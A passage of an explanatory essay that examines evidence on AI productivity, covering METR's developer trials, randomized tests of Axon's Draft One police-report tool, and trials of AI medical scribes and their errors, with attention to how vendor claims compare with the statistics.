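Now the developer withholds two of the four tasks on which AI helps most. The trial sees eight tasks, which take 480 minutes without AI and 402 with it:

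(480 − 402) ÷ 480 = 16% saved

If the developer withholds all four tasks, the estimated saving falls to 5%. The coin flips are fair in each case, and 5% is correct for the six remaining tasks, but it is a poor estimate for the developer's work as a whole. Adding more tasks of the same sort would narrow the confidence interval around 5% without moving it closer to 23%. A developer who refuses to join the study has the same effect on the average across developers.

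*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some sign of this pattern in the tasks that developers did submit. This reanalysis found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot. If the withheld tasks were more extreme versions of these, the true overall speedup would be higher than 6%, though the data cannot show by how much.

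Some developers also left tasks unfinished after being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unlike withholding tasks beforehand, this undoes the randomization. If developers abandon the hardest tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks completed without AI will be easier than those completed with it, and AI will look slower than it is. Timing had also become harder, because a developer who hands one task to an agent and works on another while waiting has no obvious number of minutes to report for either.

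METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI and that developers in early 2026 were getting more of a speedup than in early 2025. It bases this partly on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The first trial showed that developers' impressions of their speedup can be wrong, so the conversations can't establish the size either.

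### Evidence on current coding agents

Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, so the 19% slowdown applies to the tools of that time and is not a reliable estimate for the agents in use at the end of 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

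METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. Its November pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster and randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group did in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The result is randomized and covers current tools, but it comes from one easily scored task and compares two models with each other, not work with AI to work without it.

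*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), an observational study, gives one reason why faster coding may not lead to much more finished software. It used records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times, and compared changes at firms after adoption with changes at firms that had not yet adopted it. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. A study that measures time only until the programmer submits the code would miss this extra work. METR's 2025 trial counted the programmer's time on changes after review, but not the reviewer's time.

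METR also spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns the progress of a whole laboratory, where AI does far more than help individual programmers with their tasks.

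## Timing and grading police reports written with Axon's Draft One

Police reports help prosecutors decide whom to charge and judges decide whom to release on bail. Officers write them almost every day, and many resent the paperwork. In April 2024, Axon, which makes Tasers and dominates the American market for police body cameras, released Draft One, which writes the first draft of a report for the officer. Like coding assistants, it is sold mainly as a way to save time.

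### From body-camera audio to a draft

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer picks the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether anyone was arrested, and chooses a length between 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate them. An LLM then writes the narrative.

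Draft One uses body camera audio but not video. If an officer sees a bloody knife and doesn't mention it, the knife won't be in the draft unless the officer adds it. An officer in East Palo Alto, California, said in KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write* that she now makes a point of describing such things aloud.

Checking the draft takes time. It has bracketed placeholders where information is missing, and the officer must deal with them before submitting the report. Departments can also make the software insert obvious errors, to catch officers who don't read the draft, or require a minimum amount of editing. Finally, the officer signs a statement that the report is accurate.

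### Where the 82% came from

At the launch, Axon quoted a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, whose department had tested the tool and seen "an 82% decrease in time spent writing reports", according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former police officer, said in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* that the number came from officers' own estimates. KQED reported different figures from the same department, an average of eight minutes per report with Draft One and 23 without:

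(23 − 8) ÷ 23 = 65%

Axon now makes the smaller claim on its website that Draft One halves writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

When Proof News asked about the gap between Axon's figures and independent research, a spokesperson said the figures reflected the experience of many agencies. She added that Draft One had saved officers 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, which works out to 22 minutes per report. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of another system that drafts police reports from transcribed audio, gives almost the same number. Officers told them the system saved 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81% of the usual time. The match may be a coincidence, but Axon may also have calculated its total by multiplying officers' average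 estimate by the number of reports.

### The trial in Manchester

The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, was the first to test Draft One and wanted an evaluation before adopting it fully. For *No Man's Hand* (2024), Adams, Barter and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write reports as usual. Officers could opt out beforehand, so all 85 were willing to take part. The AI group watched a 17-minute training video at roll call in May 2024.

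The team preregistered the trial and had no outside funding, so the trial was independent of Axon. It was not independent of the customer, because the second author, Matthew Barter, is a lieutenant in the department. A department might want a new tool to look good, or want a reason not to pay for it. Barter's role is less of a concern than it would be in a study based on opinions, because the writing times came from computer logs.

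The department's records system logs when an officer opens a new report and when the officer submits it for review. The study's only outcome was the number of minutes between those two times, for 755 reports. This measure doesn't rely on officers' memories, but it includes interruptions. If an officer opens a report, leaves for an emergency and finishes the next morning, the measured time includes the whole night.

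In the main analysis, which allowed for some officers being faster than others, reports in the AI group took 29.7 minutes less, with a standard error of 39.6. The 95% confidence interval is:

−29.7 ± 1.96 × 39.6 = −107 to +48 minutes

The control group's reports took 111 minutes on average. An 82% cut would save 91 minutes, which is inside the interval, so the main preregistered analysis can't rule out Axon's claim. The team had calculated that 351 reports per group would be enough to detect a saving of ten minutes, assuming the same standard deviation as in the department's past reports, 47 minutes. In the trial the standard deviation was about 519 minutes, so the estimate was far less precise than the team had expected.

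A few extremely long reports caused most of this, so the team ran further analyses, which it had not preregistered, to limit their influence. One used the logarithm of the time, which gives very long reports less weight and measures the change as a percentage. The others left out long reports. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Reports analysed | Change with AI | 95% confidence interval |
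|---|---|---|
| All, in minutes (preregistered) | 30 minutes shorter | 107 shorter to 48 longer |
| All, using logarithms | 2% shorter | 20% shorter to 20% longer |
| All but the longest 5% | 3 minutes longer | 4 shorter to 10 longer |
| Only those under an hour | No clear change | 3 minutes shorter to 4 longer |

The last row is the least reliable. If Draft One cut an 80-minute report to 50 minutes, the analysis would include that report in the AI group but exclude a similar 80-minute report from the control group. This would hide the saving and might even make the tool look slower. Excluding only the longest 5% of reports causes less distortion.

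The logarithmic analysis is the best guide to a typical report, which took the control group about 43 minutes. It rules out a time saving of more than about 20%, which contradicts both the original claim of 82% and the current claim of half. Draft One could still save a few minutes per report. The team also compared each group's reports with its own earlier ones, 6,084 in all over a year, and again found no significant saving.

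Officers in the AI group may have written some reports without the tool, which would make its measured effect smaller. But if Draft One cut the time by 82% whenever they used it, an overall saving of no more than 20% would mean they used it for at most about 13% of their reports.

A better defence of Axon's figure is that Draft One writes only the narrative, while the log records time spent on the whole report. Adams and colleagues note that officers also have to make separate entries for each witness, suspect and piece of property. If the narrative takes a fifth of the time, writing it 82% faster saves only 16% of the total, and the trial's results don't rule out a saving that small. Many officers also already used templates for common incidents, so there may have been less typing to save. Still, a department that buys the tool to get officers back on patrol needs the whole report to take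 less time.

Adams told KQED that the result was from "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". The product has changed since 2024, and Axon's 2026 guide lists the suggestions for missing details as a recent update. These suggestions might reduce how much editing officers have to do.

### What officers and departments concluded

Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the department's officers after the trial for *Writing at the speed of hype*. Of the officers given Draft One, 48% said it saved them time. Their views of its speed, usefulness and quality did not differ significantly from those of the control group, so using it seems to have changed few officers' opinions of it. Supervisors thought it had noticeably improved the reports.

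In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams said that the officers who reported savings were wrong, which goes a little too far. Some officers could have gained time and others lost it even with an average saving near zero, and about nine reports per officer, of very uneven length, are too few to tell which officers did. But officers' impressions are clearly poor evidence of an average saving, as were the impressions of METR's programmers. Barter's explanation to Proof News was that editing a draft feels like saving time because it takes less thought than writing one.

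Manchester stopped using Draft One in 2024. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also dropped it after a three-month trial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, quotes the deputy chief as saying that the department had hoped for significant time savings but did not find them. Reviewing the drafts took up much of the time saved by generating them, and officers had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud.

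Other departments are more satisfied with Draft One. In Campbell, California, officers estimated that it saved them about 50 hours in total in the first month. None of these departments' accounts includes a control group, so they are weak evidence for or against the Manchester trial's findings.

Axon has since had trouble with Form One, a simpler product that fills in details such as names and addresses. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), citing a Forbes investigation, an officer in Lafayette, Indiana, complained that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes because of errors. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished tool.

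### Grading the reports blind

Draft One could still be worth buying if it produced better reports. Axon ran its own blinded study with 24 experts, including district attorneys and police commanders. It reported that Draft One narratives were as good as or better than officers' own on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, a list that does not include accuracy.

In a later study, Adams and others sent 80 reports from the Manchester trial to 92 senior police reviewers, who averaged almost 22 years' experience approving reports. Twenty of the reports were AI-assisted, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. The reviewers produced 354 evaluations, an average of about 4.4 per report.

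The reviewers could not tell which reports involved AI; their AUC was 0.50, the same as guessing. This makes the blinding more convincing than in the OpenEvidence studies, where graders might have recognised a product's style, and a dislike of AI can't easily explain the scores. The reviewers would have approved about 22% of the reports in each group on first reading. The composite score, which combines the separate ratings, did not differ reliably between the groups.

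The Manchester supervisors had seen an improvement that these reviewers did not. The supervisors knew that their department was trying out the tool, which may have biased them. A computer analysis of the text also found that the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read.

The reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, with a p-value of .038, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 3.8% of the time if there were no true difference. Adams described the effect as moving a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly the 24th percentile to the 49th, so the effect could be large or almost nothing.

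### One low p-value among several

Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. When there is no true difference, a single measure has a 5% chance of passing that test by luck and a 95% chance of failing it. The ACLU lists five measures in the study (clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and utility). If they were independent and the tool affected none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

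1 − 0.95⁵ = 1 − 0.774 = 22.6%

The study's abstract mentions six ratings rather than five, which would raise the chance of at least one false positive to 26%. The simplest fix for this multiple-comparisons problem, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests, the threshold drops from .05 to .01, so the p-value of .038 is no longer significant.

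That correction is probably too strict here because the ratings are unlikely to be independent. A reviewer who finds a report sloppy may mark it down on everything. If all five ratings always moved together, they would amount to one test, and the chance of a false alarm would be 5%. The true chance is presumably between 5% and 23%.

The study's abstract also reports that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six ratings. If each rating were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all six going the same way would be:

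2 × (½)⁶ = 3.1%

But this calculation is also valid only if the ratings are independent. If reviewers mark a report up or down as a whole, six results in the same direction are not surprising. Correlation between the ratings therefore makes the accuracy result more convincing, but it weakens the evidence from all six results pointing the same way.

None of this would affect the accuracy result if the team had named accuracy in advance as the primary outcome. Adams correctly argues that accuracy matters most because prosecutors, defence lawyers and juries rely on the reports, but giving that reason after seeing the results does not remove the problem.

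The accuracy finding is a warning, but it needs a larger study to confirm it because it rests on only 20 AI-assisted reports. The scores also measure what Adams calls "perceived accuracy", so a reviewer could give a low score to a report that matched the video. The managers approved AI-assisted reports just as often as the others, although the ACLU's commentary treats the accuracy finding as proof that experienced managers recognise AI reports as a step backwards. The study is better evidence that Draft One did not improve the reports much than that it made them worse.

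### The missing first drafts

The reviewers graded finished reports, which mix the tool's work with the officer's. If 2% of the statements in a department's finished reports are wrong, the AI may have got 2% wrong and the officers corrected nothing, or it may have got 20% wrong and the officers corrected nine errors out of ten. These are very different problems, and reviewers would need the first drafts to distinguish them.

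For about its first two years, Draft One did not normally keep a first draft that could be checked. EFF found in July 2025 that the draft disappeared once the officer had copied the text and closed the window. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the software. Some departments could not list the reports written with it. A product manager at Axon had told police customers that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes a statement in which Axon said it had copied the existing police practice of saving only the final, approved report.

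Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme in which an LLM compares each draft with the submitted report, removes personal details and summarises the changes for the company. Agencies can opt out. Axon could use the summaries to learn how often officers correct particular kinds of error, which is what an outside evaluator would most like to know.

The law has begun to change this. California's SB 524 requires police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025) lists the bill as passed on 10 October 2025. According to the text on FindLaw, police must also disclose the use of AI in the report and record who used it and which footage it drew on. EFF explains that Utah's SB 180 requires a disclaimer and an accuracy check, but EFF mentions a duty to keep the draft only for California.

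Axon now appears to let departments keep first drafts. Its May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the auditing tools. But the guide still warns that in one version of the product, officers' unfinished work exists only in a browser tab. California's law doesn't give researchers a right to see the drafts, so an outside study would still need a department's cooperation.

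### A British pilot with another tool

*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) examined the AI's own text. Hertfordshire Constabulary in England piloted the tool, called ADA, which turns the audio of video calls with domestic abuse victims into draft witness statements. The evaluators work at the Open University, but the police force supplied the timing data.

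Those data suggest that ADA added 18.5 minutes of work per incident. Investigations took 54 minutes longer, including paperwork, and calls that involved no crime took 14 minutes longer. Adams cites the 18.5 minutes as further evidence against vendors' claims, but the evaluators call the evidence on productivity inconclusive because the sample was too small and call lengths vary enormously. Nobody randomized the calls, and officers may have spent longer on the ones with ADA because they were being more careful. The pilot also tested only the first version of ADA, and the evaluators supported testing the second.

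The errors in the developers' log included a description of a woman's height and hair that nobody had given in the interview, and a clear sky that no witness had mentioned. Invented details like these became rarer during the pilot. Officers who had difficulty writing, including some with dyslexia, reported the largest time savings, while experienced writers spent longer correcting the drafts.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also compared an AI statement with an officer's statement from the same interview. In the officer's version, a man knocked the phone out of the witness's hand when she called the emergency number. In ADA's version, he took the phone and disconnected the call. English police have to disclose every version of an AI-assisted statement in cases that go to court, so a defence lawyer could find such a difference. The evaluators expect disclosure to add at least three documents to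 each case.

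## Trials of AI scribes in doctors' offices

An AI scribe, a tool much like Draft One, records a doctor's visit with a patient and drafts the medical note. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the doctor asks everyone in the room for consent and starts the recording on a phone. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and an LLM condenses it into a note. The draft appears in the patient's electronic record soon after the recording ends, and the doctor edits and signs it, according to *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026).

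Doctors spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to earlier research cited in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). Vendors promise that AI scribes will reduce that time and the burnout that goes with it. A year after launching its scribe, DAX Copilot, Microsoft reported that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago spent 24% less time drafting notes. Fox's *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds* reports this claim alongside a study at Atrium Health that compared 112 DAX users with 103 other clinicians over 180 days. The users as a group were hardly more efficient, though those who relied on DAX most spent about 7% less time on documentation.

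*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so it could not show how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

### The UCLA trial

The health system of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wanted to choose a scribe for all its doctors and ran a randomized trial first. The trial, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), compared Nabla, DAX and usual care among 238 physicians in 14 specialties from November 2024 to January 2025. UCLA and the National Institutes of Health funded the trial. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Lukac called it the first randomized trial to test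 the technology rigorously. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) had reported a randomized trial of DAX some months earlier, but with only 45 clinicians.

With about 79 doctors in each group, a simple lottery could easily have put too many slow writers in one of them. The UCLA team therefore used covariate-constrained randomization, in which a computer generates many random assignments, discards those where the groups differ too much on chosen characteristics, and picks one of the rest at random. The team balanced the groups on time spent on notes, burnout score and clinic days per week.

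The primary outcome was the change in each doctor's average time per note, taken from the record system's logs. The team compared the second month of the trial with the previous six months, using logarithms so that the result is a percentage. Unlike the police log in Manchester, medical record systems can leave out interruptions. The UCSF logs, for example, count only the time a doctor is actively reading, writing or editing notes.

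Logs also avoid relying on doctors' impressions, which are as unreliable as those of programmers and police officers. In the UCSF study, 86.5% of surveyed physicians thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but their answers had no overall association with the changes in their logged time. Physicians whose logged time had not changed still had a 31% predicted chance of saying the scribe had cut it significantly.

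UCLA describes the trial as preregistered, but the team submitted the registration on 9 December, five weeks after the trial began, according to the registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2026). This was late, but the second month had only just started, so the team can't have seen most of the data for the primary outcome.

Time per note fell by 9.5% more in the Nabla group than in the control group (confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). For DAX the difference was 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% cut to a 5.9% increase. In seconds the gains look smaller. Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49, a drop of 41 seconds, while the control group's time fell by 18 seconds without any scribe. The difference is 23 seconds. For a doctor who writes 20 notes a day:

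23 × 20 = 460 seconds = 7 minutes 40 seconds

The confidence interval implies a saving of about 1.5 to 14 minutes a day. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports that DAX saved 5 seconds per note, or less than two minutes a day.

These averages include visits for which doctors did not use the scribe. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla saved time only when doctors used it, it saved about 78 seconds on each of those notes (23 ÷ 0.295). Doctors presumably used it where they expected it to help most, so it might save less time per note if they used it for every visit. The trial also doesn't clearly refute Microsoft's claim, because a 24% saving on a third of visits would be an 8% saving overall, which is just inside the confidence interval for DAX.

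### Whether Nabla beat DAX

Nabla and DAX could be equally effective. Their confidence intervals overlap a great deal, and neither result would be surprising if both products really saved 5%. Only Nabla's result was statistically significant, but two similar products can easily fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

The preprint of *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared Nabla and DAX directly. Nabla users spent 7.8% less time per note than DAX users (interval 0.1% to 15.5%, p = .05). This is borderline evidence, and weaker still because it was one of three comparisons between the groups. The abstract of the published version omits this comparison. The researchers called the two products' performance "remarkably similar".

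*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) used a design better suited to comparing products. It randomly assigned 160 clinicians at Duke to start with one of two scribes and then switch to the other, so that each clinician's results with the two products could be compared. One product saved 3.2 minutes a day more than the other (1.5 to 4.9), and clinicians liked it better. Products can therefore differ, at least slightly, but the abstract identifies these two only as A and B.

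DAX did as well as Nabla on burnout at UCLA. On a 10-to-50 scale of working conditions and burnout, DAX users improved by 2.8 points more than the control group and Nabla users by 2.7. Scores for task load and exhaustion also fell in both groups, although for Nabla the intervals just included zero. If scribes reduced burnout by saving time, DAX users should have improved less than Nabla users. Perhaps doctors are relieved not to have to type and remember everything while talking to a patient, even if the note takes just as long. Or perhaps doctors who knew they had been given a new tool expected to feel better and answered the survey accordingly. Lukac and colleagues call the improvements "potential" and want larger trials to confirm them.

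### A trial with staggered starts

A health system that plans to give everyone a scribe may not want a permanent control group, and it can't train everybody in the same week. A stepped-wedge trial makes use of the delay. Everyone gets the tool eventually, but chance decides who gets it first. With three groups and four periods, the schedule looks like this:

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
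|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Usual care | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| Second | Usual care | Usual care | Scribe | Scribe |
| Third | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Scribe |

In period 2, researchers can compare the first group with the other two over the same weeks, so events such as the start of the flu season affect both sides of the comparison. By period 4 everyone has the tool, so researchers have to use data from the earlier periods to adjust for changes over time.

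*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of an AI scribe at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Sixty-six physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in two states received Abridge's scribe in three waves over 24 weeks. UW Health had bought the licences for clinical use regardless of the trial, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, and Abridge provided no funding.

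The multistate trial and the UCLA trial appeared on the same day in *NEJM AI*, a newer, separate journal from the publisher of *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* names the older journal in its text but gives the correct one in the reference at the end.

The trial had two primary outcomes, both measured by survey. A burnout score covering exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28), but the researchers did not report this as a significant improvement. Because there were two primary outcomes, they had decided to require a p-value below .025 for each. The interval for fulfilment implies a p-value of about .047, which would normally be significant. This is the Bonferroni correction from the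 police-report example, except that here it was part of the trial's design.

Clinicians also spent 22 minutes less per day on notes (10 to 33). As in Manchester, a few extreme values could have distorted the averages, this time because of how the team had scaled the log data to an eight-hour day. Removing the top 0.5% of values reduced the saving on notes only slightly, to 20 minutes. The saving on work outside normal hours was much more fragile, falling from 30 minutes per day to 11 and losing statistical significance when the team removed the top 3%.

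Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor can update the software without notice, so the scribe in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. This is a particular worry in a stepped-wedge trial, where the last group might test a different version from the first. The team monitored the scribe's performance for sudden shifts and found none.

### Adopters and non-adopters at five health systems

The largest of the three studies, by Rotenstein and colleagues, was not randomized. They collected records from five US academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025, and compared 1,809 clinicians who got access to DAX, Abridge or a third product, Ambience, with 6,772 who did not. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe.

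The researchers used difference-in-differences, the method behind the before-and-after comparison in the housing office. It subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. Before scribes arrived, future adopters spent 2.68 hours on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, and afterwards they spent 2.57. Non-adopters went from 2.55 hours to 2.66:

(2.57 − 2.68) − (2.66 − 2.55) = −0.11 − 0.11 = −0.22 hours, or about 13 minutes

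Half of that saving comes from non-adopters getting slower. This counts as a benefit of the scribe on the assumption that adopters would have slowed down by the same amount without one. The raw figures are also rough, because "afterwards" begins when the first clinician at each health system got a scribe, and many adopters got theirs later. The saving was 16.0 minutes (13.7 to 18.3), or about 10%, in the full analysis, which uses each clinician's own start date and adjusts for the month, the number of visits and each clinician's usual speed.

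Subtracting each group's starting point removes fixed differences between the groups, such as adopters having more paperwork to begin with, but not the effects of doctors choosing when to adopt. Suppose a doctor who usually spends 2.5 hours on notes spends 3 in a bad month, asks for a scribe, and is back to 2.5 the next month. A difference-in-differences estimate would show the scribe saving half an hour even if it did nothing. If this had happened often, adopters' times should have risen just before they got their scribes, but the monthly estimates before adoption mostly showed no clear difference from non-adopters.

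Clinicians who expect to benefit most are also the most likely to volunteer, so the 16-minute saving could be right for them but too optimistic for colleagues who weren't interested. Rotenstein and colleagues got similar results when they excluded everyone who never adopted a scribe and used only future adopters as the control group. This makes it less likely that the result comes from comparing enthusiasts with sceptics, but it doesn't show how much time the sceptics would save.

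Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, slightly less than documentation time did, so clinicians may have spent some of the saved time on other work in the record, such as patients' messages. Work outside normal hours did not fall significantly. Clinicians who adopted the scribes saw about half a patient more per week, worth an estimated $167 a month in revenue per clinician. At UW Health, the financial benefit came instead from lower costs, which fell by $4.4 million as the number of clinicians using remote human scribes dropped from 250 to 35.

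Clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on documentation, compared with 10 minutes for the other adopters. Only 32% used it that much, and they may have been the clinicians it suited best. The study was also not fully independent, because Mass General Brigham, one of the five health systems, had invested in Abridge, and one of the researchers sat on an advisory committee of Abridge's hospital customers.

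### Time saved under the three designs

The studies report time in different units, so the UCLA rows below assume 20 notes a day and convert the percentages into minutes.

| Study and tool | Design | Time saved on notes per day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Randomized, parallel groups | 8 minutes | 1 to 14 |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | Randomized, parallel groups | 2 minutes | 8 saved to 5 lost |
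| Afshar and Baumann, Abridge | Randomized, stepped wedge | 22 minutes | 10 to 33 |
| Rotenstein and colleagues, three products | Difference-in-differences | 16 minutes | 14 to 18 |

The study without randomization has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval accounts only for chance. A large sample does not correct for differences between clinicians who chose to adopt the tool and those who did not. The study's estimate falls between those of the randomized trials, so there is no sign that self-selection inflated it greatly. However, the trials also relied on willing participants. UCLA recruited through emails and referrals from department leaders, and UW Health accepted only clinicians who were prepared to use the tool.

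How often participants used the scribe may explain most of the gap between the two trials. The median participant at UW Health used it for 71% of notes, while UCLA's doctors used it in about 30% of visits. If UCLA's doctors had used Nabla as often as that, and saved as much time with each use, they would have saved about 18 minutes instead of 8. The participants also differed. At UW Health, 79% were women, and Rotenstein and colleagues found that scribes saved women nearly twice as much documentation time as men.

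AI scribes seem to save doctors between a few minutes and about 20 minutes a day, but the recent review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the certainty of the evidence on documentation time as low. It also notes that studies of Abridge and DAX dominate the field.

The evidence on burnout is more consistent across the two trials, but it all comes from people who knew they had the tool. The five-system study did not measure burnout, but its senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that time savings this small are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout seen in earlier research.

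### Errors in the notes

A scribe could save time by writing a worse note that the doctor signs with little editing, and the logs would record this as a success. An editorial published with the five-system study criticized research so far for reflecting the outcomes "easiest to count", as quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*.

Both randomized trials checked for errors, but not thoroughly. UCLA asked doctors how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, which leaves out any errors they didn't notice. The average answer was close to "occasionally" for both products. The most common problems were missing information and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. At UW Health, an LLM graded 7,966 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but that score is hard to interpret without grades for notes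 written by people. Professional coders did compare the two kinds of note, but only on how well the final billing diagnosis matched the documentation. The match scored 6.87 out of 10 when the scribe had written the note and 5.94 when a person had.

Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, compared AI scribes with clinicians using recordings of five simulated primary care visits, with actors as patients. For each recording, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes, and six blinded raters scored every note, according to NEJM Clinician. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The scribes did worse on accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness, among other qualities, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Federal Practitioner reported that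 in a case of back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3.

Some test conditions put the scribes at a disadvantage. Two recordings had accented speech, one had background noise and one had speakers wearing masks, and the gaps were widest with noise and masks. The clinicians also wrote without the pressure of a full waiting room. But real clinics are noisy, and patients have accents. Hospitals can't use the study to choose a product, because contracts kept the researchers from interpreting the results for individual vendors.

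Nobody had edited the AI notes, although doctors are supposed to correct a draft before signing it. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on the edited notes that go into patients' records. In the research on police reports, reviewers saw the finished reports but not the drafts. Nobody therefore knows what share of the AI's mistakes people catch in either field. Anderson's own 2025 study of five scribes found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, so patient safety depends a good deal on how well doctors edit the notes.

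Omissions may be especially hard to catch. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI at Columbia University's nursing school, told Federal Practitioner that omissions are by far the most common type of error and that the rest of the note still reads coherently. Like Draft One, a scribe misses anything nobody says aloud, such as swelling that the doctor sees but doesn't mention.

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to healthcare providers. All 20 products had made mistakes in simple tests. Nine invented information about patients, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health, according to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*. Some notes contained referrals for blood tests that nobody had made,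 and others had the wrong drug names. These figures count products that failed at least once, so they don't show how often notes contain errors. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reported that Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the tests were several years old and that newer systems are better. The products have probably improved, but the VHA results, published in April 2026, suggest that errors were still a problem.

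### Nabla's account of the UCLA trial

Nabla, whose product did best in the UCLA trial, announced the result in December 2025. Its release, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), gives the 9.5% correctly and calls the effects on burnout "potential", as the researchers did. It also correctly describes Nabla as the only scribe in the trial with a significant improvement in the primary outcome, but it then contrasts that result with DAX's 1.7% without mentioning that the direct comparison between the two was borderline.

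Nabla's release calls the time saving "meaningful" without giving it in seconds. It also leaves out that doctors used Nabla in fewer than a third of visits and occasionally found clinically significant errors in the notes. UCLA's press release reported both the seconds and the errors. Nabla's release also understates the size of the trial. It gives more than 48,000 visits as the total across the scribe and control groups, but that figure covers only the two scribe groups (24,696 + 23,653 = 48,349). With the control group, there were about 72,000.

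## A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening

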